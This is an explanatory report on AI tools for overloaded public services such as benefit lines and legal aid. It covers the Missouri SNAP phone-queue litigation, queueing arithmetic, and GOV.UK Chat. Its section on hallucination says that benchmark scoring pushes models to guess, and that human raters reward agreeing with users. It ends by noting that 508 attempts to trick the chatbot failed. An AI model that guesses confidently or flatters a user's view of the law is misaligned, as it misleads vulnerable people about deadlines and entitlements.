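# AI tools for answering, triage and referral in overloaded public services

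## What these tools do and why overloaded services want them

Frontline services are government and charitable organisations that deal directly with people who need public help. They include benefit offices, advice charities, legal aid programmes and telephone helplines, and many receive more requests than their advisers can handle. AI tools can take on part of that work by answering questions, identifying what kind of problem someone has, sorting requests by urgency and pointing people to a service that can help. Recent tools run on language models, which are AI systems that produce text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agency that pays a benefit still decides who gets it.

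### From an eviction notice to a referral

In 2025 a tenant wrote to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) reprints the message, one of 419 sent over a few weeks. The tenant had received an eviction notice after months of unpaid rent, could not work, and was dealing with a life-threatening illness in the family. The tenant said the request was urgent but that they would have to wait until they met with a lawyer to explain why they had missed rent.

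Someone at the service now has to do several things with this message, each of which has its own name. Orientation means helping a person understand what kind of problem they have and which services exist for it. This tenant has already worked out that the problem is a legal one, whereas in research cited by Steenhuis only 29% of people with a legal problem recognised it as such. Even those who do may not know what lawyers call it. Someone who has trouble getting Social Security disability benefits, for example, would have to find "Administrative Law" in the Oregon bar's list of 244 categories. The tenant may also have problems that aren't in the message. Someone who cannot work might qualify for a benefit, which might help with the arrears as much as a lawyer could. Citizens Advice's *All our impact* reports that the people the charity's advisers help in England and Wales have an average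 of six interrelated problems each.

Intake is the first contact, in which a service collects the facts it needs to accept, refuse or redirect a request. For an eviction, those facts would include the date on the notice, the date of any court hearing, the county and, because legal aid programmes have income limits, the household's income. The tenant's message contains none of these.

Triage means sorting requests by urgency or by the kind of help they need. For example, a tenant with a hearing on Thursday should go ahead of one with two months left. Some cases cannot wait at all. Inform USA (2024), the US professional body for information and referral services, expects staff to recognise the warning signs of suicide or violence even when the caller only implies them.

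Referral means directing a person to a named service that can help. Staff can read out a phone number or make what Inform USA calls a warm transfer, in which they stay on the line until the other organisation answers, introduce the caller and then hang up. According to Steenhuis, the intake worker may find a suitable lawyer, but may also conclude that the law offers no remedy, for example because a time limit has passed, or that the problem is not a legal one. A referral to the wrong place can be worse than a slow one, because the notice period keeps running while the tenant waits for an office that handles other kinds of cases.

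### How much demand there is

The Oregon State Bar fields about 100,000 inquiries a year, and for several years trained staff matched them to lawyers by hand. The Virginia Legal Aid Society, which serves only the southern part of its state, takes about 18,000 calls. The free US helpline 211, which connects callers to local services, made 19 million referrals in 2025, according to United Way Worldwide's *Housing Insecurity Emerges as Most Pressing Need Across the U.S* (2026). It has a little over 2,400 staff, an average of just under 8,000 referrals each that year.

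The 211 network counts a referral each time a specialist directs someone to a specific service, so one call can produce several. United Way Worldwide's *211 Helpline Data Reveals Most Pressing U.S. Community Needs* (2025) reported 16.8 million requests and more than 18 million referrals for 2024. The same person may also have called more than once, so the referral total is not a count of people.

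Counts of contacts also don't show how many people go without help. In the United States, *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (Glover, 2025) cites a finding that legal aid organisations with federal funding from the Legal Services Corporation turn away at least half of the requests they receive, and over 60% in Boston. For the UK, AdviceUK's *The public mandate for free advice services* (2026) reports that 51% of the advice organisations in its member survey had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. Only 188 members answered, and AdviceUK warns against treating them as representative of the sector. Its separate poll of 3,014 adults is more reliable. It found that 63% had dealt with at least one common problem such as debt, housing or benefits in the previous year, and 49% were confident that they could find free, independent advice tomorrow if they needed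 it.

Overloaded services often fall short at intake. Stanford Law School worked with a legal aid society that had helped over 1,200 households with eviction and other landlord-tenant problems in the first half of 2024, and identified intake as the critical bottleneck. Clients who cannot get through intake, or whom the service wrongly screens out, get no help. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *HoosierHelp* that good round-the-clock referral by humans takes a lot of labour and money, which makes it hard to solve the problem by hiring more people. Behnke (2026), in *Innovating for Access*, interviewed staff of US legal services organisations, along with vendors and other experts, in autumn 2025. Some organisations already had AI tools for triage and intake or were building them, and others did not know where to start.

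Much of the contact with these services already involves little or no individual advice. Citizens Advice gave 2.4 million people one-to-one advice in 2025-26 and had 20 million visits to its website. More than 6 million people contacted StepChange, a UK debt charity, in 2025, and 163,000 completed full debt advice. A tool that handles simple questions well could plausibly free advisers to handle the rest.

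There are two reasons to be cautious about how much these tools can help. First, people are more likely to want a human as their problem gets worse. In AdviceUK's poll, the preference for face-to-face advice rose from 20% when a problem first appears to 50% as it escalates. Second, advice is often not what is scarce, and referring people faster does not create space in a full shelter. 211 made 6 million housing referrals in 2025, yet local 211 leaders named housing as the biggest unmet need, meaning that their communities did not have enough housing help to refer people to.

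### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting which piece of text comes next. When a tenant types a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer plausibly follows the question and is usually true, but the model has not looked it up, and no step in the process checks its accuracy.

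A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking one model for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such errors by arguing that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. It proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would mislabel statements as valid or invalid. When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, the model mislabels few statements, so the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage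 of training, even if the text contains no errors.

Much of what frontline services tell people seems to consist of specific facts that, like a person's birthday, a language model can't infer from general patterns. The opening hours of a county legal aid office, or the documents a food bank asks for, may appear on only one web page or on none. Li and colleagues make the related criticism of general-purpose chatbots that eligibility criteria and required documents may be missing from the public web.

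Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed answers, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who optimise for benchmarks end up with models that guess. They propose subtracting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is then p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, which seems roughly appropriate for a question about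 an eviction deadline.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is that human raters, whose judgments developers use in training, tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a tenant who writes "surely they can't evict me while someone here is ill" may get more agreement than the law supports. The second is a 2024 mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof matters less to a frontline service than it might seem, because those inputs include many questions no tenant will ask, and it gives no error rate for the questions tenants do ask. However, larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, so it is realistic to expect a tool to decline to answer some questions and send the person elsewhere, which is known as abstention.

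Models have improved quickly, but they still don't recall facts reliably from memory. As of September 2026, the most accurate model on a demanding benchmark of factual knowledge answered 67% of the questions correctly, according to the *All evaluations* page of Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs the benchmark.

Most services therefore have reason not to rely on what the model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first finds passages in documents the organisation has chosen, and the model then writes its answer from them. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* describes the steps. The system splits the documents into short chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers,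 ranks them and gives the model the best ones along with the question. When a rule changes, the organisation can replace the page without retraining the model.

The aim is a grounded answer, in which the retrieved documents support every statement. Bad indexing or a weak similarity measure can bring up the wrong passages. *AI Insights* warns that if the passages are incomplete or contradict one another, the model may still invent details to make the reply coherent. Kalai and colleagues add that the incentive to guess remains whenever the search doesn't find what is needed.

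Even a fully grounded answer can mislead. Suppose one page of official guidance gives the notice period for tenants and another makes an exception for people who live with their landlord. If the search finds only the first page, the guidance supports every sentence of the answer, but the answer is still wrong for a lodger. The answer is also wrong for a lodger if the search finds both pages but nobody has asked whether the person lives with their landlord. A human adviser can make this mistake too, but much of an adviser's training is in asking such questions.

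### Information, advice and decision

The lodger's case depends on a distinction that advice services made long before AI. The Scottish Government's *Scottish National Standards for Information and Advice Providers* (2009) put information, signposting and explanation in one category, which includes tasks such as explaining a possession order (a court order that returns a home to its owner). Casework is a separate category that begins when an adviser interviews the person to identify the problem and judges whether they have a case to pursue. Telling someone that a landlord must give notice in writing is therefore information, while telling them that their notice is invalid and they can fight it is advice on their own case.

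Deciding entitlement is a different task. For example, a state agency decides whether a household qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit. An agency can also issue a procedural denial, which means it refuses a benefit because the applicant missed a step such as an interview, whether or not they were eligible. This is one way someone can lose a benefit because nobody answered the phone.

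Information is harder to separate from advice with a language model than with a leaflet, because the model can respond to a person's circumstances. If a tenant pastes in an eviction notice and asks "do I have to leave by the 14th?", a reply that states the general rule is information and a reply of "no" is advice, and the model will produce either one just as fluently. A tool can also cause harm without having the power to decide cases. If it wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify and they never apply, they have no decision to appeal, as they would if the agency had refused them.

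### Four functions

A tool can answer the public directly, usually from official documents, as GOV.UK Chat does for the UK government's website. It can also assist advisers, who ask it a client's question and pass on what they judge to be sound. Caddy, a tool for charity advisers, is designed to work this way. A tool can also identify a person's problem from their own description and refer them to a matching service. Steenhuis built the FETCH classifier to do this, and Li and colleagues test the same task with the HoosierHelp benchmark. Finally, a tool can flag urgent messages, such as one that mentions a hearing on Thursday or a violent partner, so that a person reads them first.

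Identifying and flagging are more serious tasks than they may look, even though the tool gives no answer that could be wrong in law. The Scottish standards count a diagnostic interview as casework, and sorting errors are harder to notice than wrong answers. A tenant can show a wrong answer to someone who knows better, but an urgent message that the tool fails to flag stays in the queue with the others.

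## Measuring the queue and estimating what a tool would relieve

Before a service chooses a tool, it needs to know how many people are trying to reach it, what they want and how many give up. Ordinary call statistics are a poor guide to this because they count calls rather than people. Missouri's SNAP phone lines are an unusually well-documented example because a lawsuit put years of their records into court files.

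### The Missouri call centres

Applicants for SNAP must complete an interview. Missouri's Department of Social Services has a federal waiver, so it doesn't have to schedule each interview and instead sends applicants a letter telling them to call within five days. If 30 days pass without an interview, its computer system automatically denies the application, no matter how many times the applicant has called.

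In *Holmes v. Knodell* (May 2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri found that the phone system was overwhelmed. In July 2023 the average caller waited more than 50 minutes to speak to someone. Callers hung up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and many calls never reached it. When the queue was full, the system added two hours to the estimated wait, and if that went past closing time, it played a recording and ended the call. It turned away 64,053 calls from the interview queue in July 2023. In the first half of that year it routinely began turning calls away by 2 p.m., although the lines were open until 6.

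Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and no internet access, called in January 2022 and heard that 472 people were ahead of her. She waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day, 692 people were ahead of her. The department denied her application in February because she had not completed the interview, though it never disputed that she was eligible. She got her benefits in March 2023, after suing.

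Another plaintiff, Denise Davis, tried the chat feature on the department's website twice, and both times it directed her back to the phone line. The website's chatbot could book phone appointments, but there were only fifteen slots an hour statewide for applicants and everyone else who wanted to talk to the department. A more capable chatbot would have filled those slots faster without adding any. The booking system also took no account of deadlines.

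The district court ruled that eligible applicants have a property interest in SNAP benefits and that the department had given them no realistic opportunity to complete an interview. It found that denying, on day 30, every application that lacked an interview, regardless of the applicant's attempts to complete one, was arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process. The department's phone system had caused many of these procedural denials.

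Little had changed a year later. In a follow-up order, *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), named for the department's new director, the district court reported that the average wait on the interview line in March 2025 was 49 minutes and 37 seconds, and the longest was over six hours. The department had rejected 48.22% of applications solely because the applicant had not completed an interview. The court ordered it to answer 90% of callers within 20 minutes and to reject no more than 20% of applications for this reason.

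Those targets no longer apply. In *Holmes v. Bax* (2026), Judge Shepherd, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the due process finding for Holmes and Davis but threw out the claims under the SNAP statute, which individuals cannot enforce in court. The appeals court also vacated the order because the district court had not considered whether the plaintiffs had another adequate legal remedy, and because the order covered every applicant in the state when only a few people had sued. The case has gone back to the district court.

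### What to count

The district court had made the department report monthly on waiting times, calls turned away, callers who hung up and how long they had waited, and denials for missed interviews. This is a good starting list for any service with a phone queue, but several of the numbers are easy to misread.

The average wait across all callers can be misleading. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, analysed records from four of the Missouri call centres. At one of them the typical average wait was 39 minutes across all callers but 118 minutes for callers who got through. Those who hung up early brought the overall average down. If a service reports only the overall figure, that figure could improve because callers are giving up sooner.

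Another figure is the share of procedural denials. It is about half in the 2024 ruling, but in one place this means half of all applications in a month and in another it means half of all denials. These can be very different. If an agency denies 60% of applications and half of those denials are for missed interviews, it has denied 30% of all applications on procedural grounds.

Labels can mislead too. In early 2023 the department changed the recording that callers heard when the queue was full, so that it suggested the online chat, the website or a local office. It then logged these calls as "redirected" instead of "deflected", although the callers still hadn't reached anyone who could interview them. A service that adds a chatbot could easily make the same mistake by counting everyone it sends there as helped.

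The most important missing number is how many calls come from the same person. The Missouri records don't show this, although the department asked callers to its interview line for a case number or Social Security number, so it could probably have worked it out. A service without such identifiers can match phone numbers, which is cruder but much better than nothing. Staff can also record, for a few hundred calls, what the caller wanted and whether an earlier contact had caused the call.

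### Callers who hang up and call again

Managers often plan call-centre staffing with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The standard formula for impatient callers, Erlang-A, assumes that each caller will wait only a limited, random time before hanging up. It also assumes that callers who hang up never call back, so that every hang-up permanently shortens the queue.

That may be reasonable for a shop whose customers can buy elsewhere, but people who need SNAP can't get it from another provider, so they call again. According to Daw and colleagues, federal guidance for SNAP call centres mentions Erlang-A but says that standard models may not fit these services.

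Their own model tracks what callers do next. Of those who hang up, some call back within hours, some after several days and some never. Of those who get through, some complete their application, while others have to call again, for example because the caseworker asked for proof of income. Successful applicants return months later to recertify, which means showing that they still qualify. People leave the system only by giving up for good or by dropping out of the benefit at recertification.

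To get usable formulas, Daw and colleagues treat callers as a continuous flow, like water through pipes, instead of as individuals who arrive at random. This works well when call volumes are large. In a call centre that stays overloaded, the flows settle into a balance in which

number of callers waiting = (λ − s) / θ.

Here λ is the number of new applicants per day, s is the number staff can deal with per day on top of repeat calls and recertifications, and θ is the rate at which waiting callers give up for good. If λ is larger than s, the queue grows until the number of people giving up for good each day equals λ − s. Callers who hang up and redial don't count towards that number, so the more determined callers are, the lower θ is and the longer the queue gets.

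### A worked example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, which leaves out recertification, a helpline gets 700 new callers a day and has the staff to complete 600 calls. A fifth of completed calls lead to another call, and 80% of callers who give up redial.

Let T be the total number of calls per day. It consists of the 700 new callers, the 120 who need another call after getting through, and 80% of the T − 600 who gave up:

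T = 700 + 120 + 0.8 × (T − 600), so T = (700 − 360) / 0.2 = 1,700.

The helpline therefore receives 1,700 calls a day from only 700 new callers. Callers give up on 1,100 of those calls, and a fifth of the 1,100, or 220, come from people who never try again. Subtracting the 480 cases that staff settle for good each day (600 answered calls minus the 120 that need another call) from the 700 new callers also gives 220, whatever the redial rate. If 90% of those who gave up redialled, the helpline would receive 2,800 calls a day and still lose 220 people.

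Now suppose the service adds a tool that answers questions online. Half of the 700 have a question it could answer, and 30% of those people try it before phoning. If it settles all 105 inquiries, 595 new callers remain, total calls fall to (595 − 360) / 0.2 = 1,175, and losses fall to 115. Each inquiry settled removes five calls, because most calls to an overloaded service are repeat attempts. This is the most optimistic case for such tools, and it holds only while the service is overloaded.

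If 35 of those 105 people come back because the answer didn't help, the figures become 1,350 calls and 150 people lost. The tool still helps, but by a third less than it seemed to.

These numbers don't include people who are misled and never return. Suppose the tool wrongly tells 20 of the 105 that they don't qualify, and they believe it. The call log would still show 1,175 calls and 115 people lost, the same as if the tool had made no mistakes, but 135 people a day would be going without help. The only way to find the other 20 is to follow up a sample of the people who used the tool.

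### How many staff Missouri would need

The example also shows how Erlang-A goes wrong. The helpline needs capacity for 875 calls a day, because it has 700 new callers and only four fifths of completed calls settle the matter. Given 700 new callers and capacity for 600 calls, Erlang-A would predict that about 100 people hang up each day and never call back, and would put the required capacity at roughly 700 calls. A manager who entered all 1,700 calls as if each came from a different person would hire far too many staff.

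Daw and colleagues used their model and Erlang-A to calculate how many staff each of the four Missouri centres would need so that fewer than 10% of callers give up.

| Centre | Average wait (minutes) | Current staff | Needed, redial model | Needed, Erlang-A | Shortfall with Erlang-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 32.5 | 52 | 8 | 84.6% |
| 2 | 38.8 | 52 | 174 | 107 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 45.5 | 72 | 195 | 177 | 9.2% |
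| 4 | 1.8 | 51 | 58 | 56 | 3.4% |

They report that Erlang-A falls short by as much as 84%, but that figure comes from centre 1, which was not overloaded. It received about 228 calls a day, while its 32.5 staff, taking 21-minute calls, could have handled over 800 in a nine-hour day. Some of them presumably had other work. Erlang-A also fits this centre very badly, with a 100% error in the average wait. The two centres with long waits are more relevant, and there Erlang-A falls short by 38.5% and 9.2%. The error is still serious at centre 2, where relying on Erlang-A would leave the service 67 people short.

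Erlang-A falls short at centre 2 even though Daw and colleagues gave it the full number of calls, including redials. The reason seems to be that serving people properly leads to more calls. With 174 staff the centre could take about 4,300 calls a day, compared with the roughly 2,900 it receives now. People who currently give up would, once they got through, call again with their documents and later to recertify, but Erlang-A assumes the number of calls stays at today's level.

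The size of this effect depends on how often people recertify. Daw and colleagues assume people do so every six months, but Shepherd's opinion describes recertification in Missouri as typically annual. If it is annual, the model probably overstates both the number of returning callers and the staff needed.

The department had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. Using the model fitted to centre 2, Daw and colleagues estimate that it could get the same result with no new staff if advisers spent 75% less time on each call. With 50 more staff, a 50% cut would be enough. These estimates are consistent because, in an overloaded centre, a proportional gain in speed has the same effect on waits as the same proportional gain in staff. Centre 2 has 52 staff, so calls a quarter as long would give it the capacity of 208, about what it would have after hiring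 150 more.

A 75% cut is not realistic, because it would shorten the average call at centre 2 from 22 minutes to five and a half. Even the 50% cut would leave only 11 minutes for an interview, and the department's automated calls tell applicants to set aside 20 to 30. An AI tool cannot take over the interview, because government staff hired under civil service rules must do the eligibility work. It could only save time on tasks before and after the interview, such as preparing the caller or writing up the notes.

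The percentages are also quite uncertain. The department's estimate of 150 was for the whole state, while the fitted results describe one centre. The records contain no direct data on redials, so Daw and colleagues inferred them from the plaintiffs' accounts and from how busy days followed other busy days. For these results they assumed that 40% of callers who hang up never try again. They say that changing this assumption changes the estimated waits but not the ranking of the options. They also estimate that extending recertification from six months to a year would be enough by itself. This would need no technology but might need a change in federal policy, and Missouri may already have done it.

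### Fewer contacts, shorter contacts and fewer repeats

A tool can reduce how many people make contact, how long each contact takes, or how many times each person has to come back. A service should decide which of these reductions it wants, because each needs different evidence. The table applies each kind of help to the invented helpline.

| Change | Calls per day | People lost per day |
|---|---|---|
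| No tool | 1,700 | 220 |
| Tool settles 105 new inquiries | 1,175 | 115 |
| Same tool, but 35 of the 105 come back | 1,350 | 150 |
| Calls take 10% less time | 1,500 | 167 |
| Share of completed calls that need another falls from 20% to 10% | 1,400 | 160 |

The UK government hopes that GOV.UK Chat will lead to **fewer contacts**. In *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, Trendall (2026) reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that, according to the responsible department, up to half of these concern questions the chatbot could deal with. This corresponds to the worked example, in which the tool could answer half of new inquiries. The figure doesn't show how many of those callers would use the chatbot, or how many would then not phone.

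Both numbers could be low. The app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, and they have to sign in and choose to use the chatbot. People who phone a benefit office may be less likely than average to do that, and some of them, like Holmes, aren't online at all. The number of questions a chatbot answers is also a poor measure of relief, because some people who use it would never have phoned. They may benefit, but their conversations don't shorten any queue.

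**Shorter contacts.** The Money Advice Trust, the UK charity that runs the helpline National Debtline, has tested a tool that drafts the letter clients receive after a call with an adviser, confirming what they discussed and what the client should do next. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) describes two pilots in which the tool produced over 500 letters from call transcripts and client records. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two to three minutes. The remaining letters, up to 8%, presumably needed more work.

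These are good results for a drafting tool, but they don't show how much time it saves. Joseph doesn't say how long the letters took before. The charity previously relied on standardised templates, which may have been quick to fill in, and it wanted clearer, more personal letters. An adviser also has to check every draft for errors, including those that need no changes. If the old letter took ten minutes of an hour's work on each case and the new one takes four, handling time falls by 10%, as in the table. If the old letter took three minutes, the tool has improved the letters but not shortened the queue. Timing twenty or thirty letters before the pilot would have settled this.

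Tools for advisers, such as Caddy, are meant to produce the same kind of saving. In either case, the time saved shortens the queue only if advisers use it to take more calls. They might reasonably use it to give each client a better conversation instead.

**Reducing repeat contacts** gets less attention, although in the example halving the share of calls that need another call helps slightly more than shortening every call by 10%. In the SNAP system, many repeat calls happen because the caseworker needs documents that the applicant didn't have ready. A tool could ask applicants about their work and household beforehand and tell them which documents to find. A clear letter might also prevent some repeat calls, if clients who understand their next steps don't have to ring back to ask. Joseph says the charity still plans to test the effect on client outcomes.

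A badly designed tool does the opposite. The chat that sent Davis back to the phone line added two contacts to her case without resolving anything.

### How much relief anyone has measured

Measurements of how much a tool relieves a queue are rare. The GOV.UK figures estimate what the chatbot could handle, and the Money Advice Trust's figures concern the quality of drafts. Neither set measures a change in the number of calls or in waiting times. The Missouri percentages come from a model, and nobody has tried the changes it describes.

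There is better evidence for simpler measures. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Boulder County, Colorado, in which SNAP applicants who received text-message reminders about flexible interviews were 10% more likely to complete the interview than those reminded by post. In another experiment, in Los Angeles, letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%. Missouri had also adopted on-demand interviews under its waiver, but its phone lines were overloaded and people kept redialling until their 30 days ran out. A change that works where there is spare capacity may therefore fail in the services that most need relief, and the same is likely true of AI tools.

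Several changes in the district court's 2025 order were this simple. For example, the court told the department to let callers request a paper application through the automated menu without waiting to speak to anyone, to text applicants before phoning them, and to offer callers an appointment when the queue was full. The order is no longer in force, but a service could make all of these changes without a language model, and should probably do so before paying for one.

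To find out whether a tool reduces calls, a service could offer it to a randomly chosen half of its website visitors and count how many in each half phone within 30 days. Comparing the two groups' waiting times would not work, because both wait in the same queue and benefit equally from any relief. To measure waiting times, a service with several separate phone lines could introduce the tool on some of them first. Comparing the months before and after the tool's introduction is weaker, since demand also changes with the season, the economy and the rules. In any of these designs, a fall in calls is good only if the number of people who get help doesn't fall too. A benefit office can check this by counting completed applications and procedural denials.

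### Demand that AI adds

AI may also lengthen the queue. Writing a complaint, a claim or an appeal used to take an evening and some confidence with official language, but a general-purpose chatbot can now draft one in a minute. People who would once have let a matter drop may now pursue it, and the service can't control this because people use their own tools. It is unclear how much this has added to the workload of benefit offices and advice charities.

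In the worked example, if AI adds 70 new contacts a day, a 10% increase, total calls rise from 1,700 to 2,050 and losses from 220 to 290. With the answering tool in place there would be 1,525 calls instead of 1,175, so two thirds of the relief would be gone. Capacity could also fall if the new letters are longer than the old ones or cite rules that don't apply, since someone has to read and check them.

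However, the services exist to meet some of this demand. Many people eligible for SNAP don't receive it. A tool that tells them they may qualify will send some of them to a service that is already full. A manager who judges the tool only by call volume would count its main benefit as a failure.

A service can roughly distinguish the two kinds of demand by tracking how many complaints and appeals arrive each month and what share succeed. If the number doubles and the success rate stays the same, most of the new letters probably come from people who would previously have gone without something they were owed. If the number doubles but the success rate halves, the extra letters mostly give staff more to read without increasing the number of successful cases.

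## Answering the public's questions from official guidance

In the worked example, a tool settled 105 inquiries a day that would otherwise have gone to the helpline. A real tool can do this only if its answer is right for the person who asked, and clear enough that they don't phone anyway to check. GOV.UK Chat is meant to do this for the whole UK government website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, has published results since the first prototype, including some unflattering ones.

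### The first prototype

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built a prototype question-answering tool in July 2023 on an OpenAI model. Colleagues from across government tried to break it, then a dozen users tested it, and then GDS invited 1,000 people to use it. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people surveyed found the responses useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK.

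The prototype treated each web page as a single passage, so it left some questions unanswered when the relevant page was too long. It hallucinated in a few cases, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. Better engineering can reduce the first two problems but may make the third worse, since people who usually get good answers have little reason to check them.

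### Choosing the sources and keeping them current

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the version that GDS tested in 2025, explains that a filter cuts these to about 100,000 by removing unsuitable content, including types of document likely to contain personal data. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the tool also doesn't use the manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority, which go into much more detail than the public guidance. This keeps answers simple, but someone with an unusual case may get only the general rule.

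Some rules aren't in a form an AI tool can use. Governing, a US magazine about state and local government, points to policies buried in PDFs and eligibility rules built into interactive calculators. A service that relies on such a calculator would need to write out the calculator's rules as text.

An answer can be out of date because the tool has an old copy of a page or because the page itself is old. The first problem has good technical solutions. GOV.UK's publishing system automatically sends each new or updated page to GOV.UK Chat's search index. The Government of Canada (2025) has a tool, AI Answers, that instead searches government websites and downloads the relevant pages each time someone asks a question. When the government announced its budget in November 2025, staff added special instructions within the hour, and the tool answered the public's questions about the announcement accurately.

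Neither method helps if the official page is wrong. Staff at Canada's employment department didn't discover that its website gave outdated instructions for submitting forms until they checked the tool's answers. This kind of error is hard for users to notice because anyone who follows the link to check the answer finds the same mistake there.

Suppose an income limit rises on 1 April, and the department updates its main page but forgets a page for carers that repeats the old figure. The search might find either page, so two people who ask the same thing in different words could get different limits. On the day of the change, staff could search the whole collection for the old figure. They could also list the questions whose answers have just changed and ask the tool each one that morning.

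Keeping guidance current is much easier with a small collection. Legal Aid of North Carolina's chatbot, the Legal Information Assistant (LIA), answers from Word documents that staff adapted from existing self-help material. The organization's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025) says that staff can edit these documents without coding, and that people in each practice area are responsible for keeping the legal information current. After Hurricane Helene in autumn 2024, staff added disaster relief information to the tool within a few days.

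A closed collection seems to give better sources as long as someone maintains it. Vals AI (2025), a testing firm, compared legal research products with ChatGPT on how well they cited relevant and valid sources. The legal products, which often search only their own databases, scored six points higher on average. ChatGPT, which could search the web, did better only on questions that needed the most recent guidance.

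### From the question to the right passages

GOV.UK Chat now splits pages at their headings, which gives about 700,000 passages, or seven per page. Each passage keeps the headings above it. A sentence such as "you must apply within one month" would be useless or misleading without the heading that identifies the benefit. Splitting can still separate a rule from its exception, so the lodger's problem can arise even when both are on the same page.

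GOV.UK Chat first rejects any question that contains a pattern such as an email address or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type, and greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer each get a different kind of response. According to the Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the search that follows matches the question to passages by meaning, then adjusts the ranking by the type of document and how current it is. GDS set the weights for this adjustment after reviewing every document type on GOV.UK.

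When the search goes wrong, the tool usually gives a fluent answer to a slightly different question, with a genuine link. UK benefits, for example, differ between England and Scotland, but the pages can look very similar. Follow-up questions add another risk. If someone asks about a carer's benefit for their mother and then types "how much can I earn?", the tool has to work out whose earnings and which benefit they mean. In Canada, answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear old chats before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate, but few people are likely to know to do so.

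Some questions are too vague to search for. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased the question, so GDS had the tool ask clarifying questions. Canada's tool also asks them, but some users didn't reply, apparently because they hadn't scrolled down to see the question, so the team added an indicator that there was more to read. A tool could also ask the question first and answer only after the person replies, though some people would presumably leave.

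### Writing, checking and declining

The model receives the passages with their headings and page descriptions, along with instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite it. GDS says this has improved accuracy and stopped the model from inventing links.

Deciding how long an answer should be is difficult, because people want short answers but the conditions in a rule are the easiest part to cut. The Open Data Institute, a UK research organisation, put more than 22,000 artificially generated questions about public services to general-purpose chatbots and compared the replies with GOV.UK. The models gave less factually accurate answers when the researchers made them more concise. They included Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, and unlike GOV.UK Chat they were not limited to official pages. The risk still seems general, since a human editor who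 halves a page of guidance also has to drop something.

Before the user sees the answer, another call to a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. Users in tests liked seeing the first words while the model was still writing the rest. GDS would like to offer this, but it would mean redesigning some of these checks. A checker that compares the draft with the retrieved passages can catch an invented deadline, but it can't detect a missing exception if the search never found the passage containing it.

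The most common criticism from the Canadian departments that evaluated answers was that links went to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. Someone who has to search again from there may well give up or phone.

A tool needs a rule for questions that the guidance doesn't fully answer. LIA replies "I don't know" to questions outside its documents, and Legal Aid of North Carolina accepts that this will sometimes frustrate people. GOV.UK Chat may give a partial answer that points to the nearest guidance. A partial answer is more helpful if the reader understands that it is partial, but an anxious reader might not. For questions about eviction or a court deadline, LIA's rule seems safer.

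General-purpose chatbots rarely abstain. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots in the Open Data Institute's study attempted every query, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. For *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, the legal advocacy group Georgia Appleseed had an attorney review chatbot replies about school problems, and no model consistently told the parent to get legal help. When a tool abstains, it should at least name someone who can answer. GDS hopes eventually to pass users to a department's staff within the same chat, though each handover would give an overloaded service another contact to handle.

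### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, which began in November 2024, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, in 2025, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the tool answered 88% of in-scope questions. The average response took 10.7 seconds. All 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the tool into giving an inappropriate answer failed.

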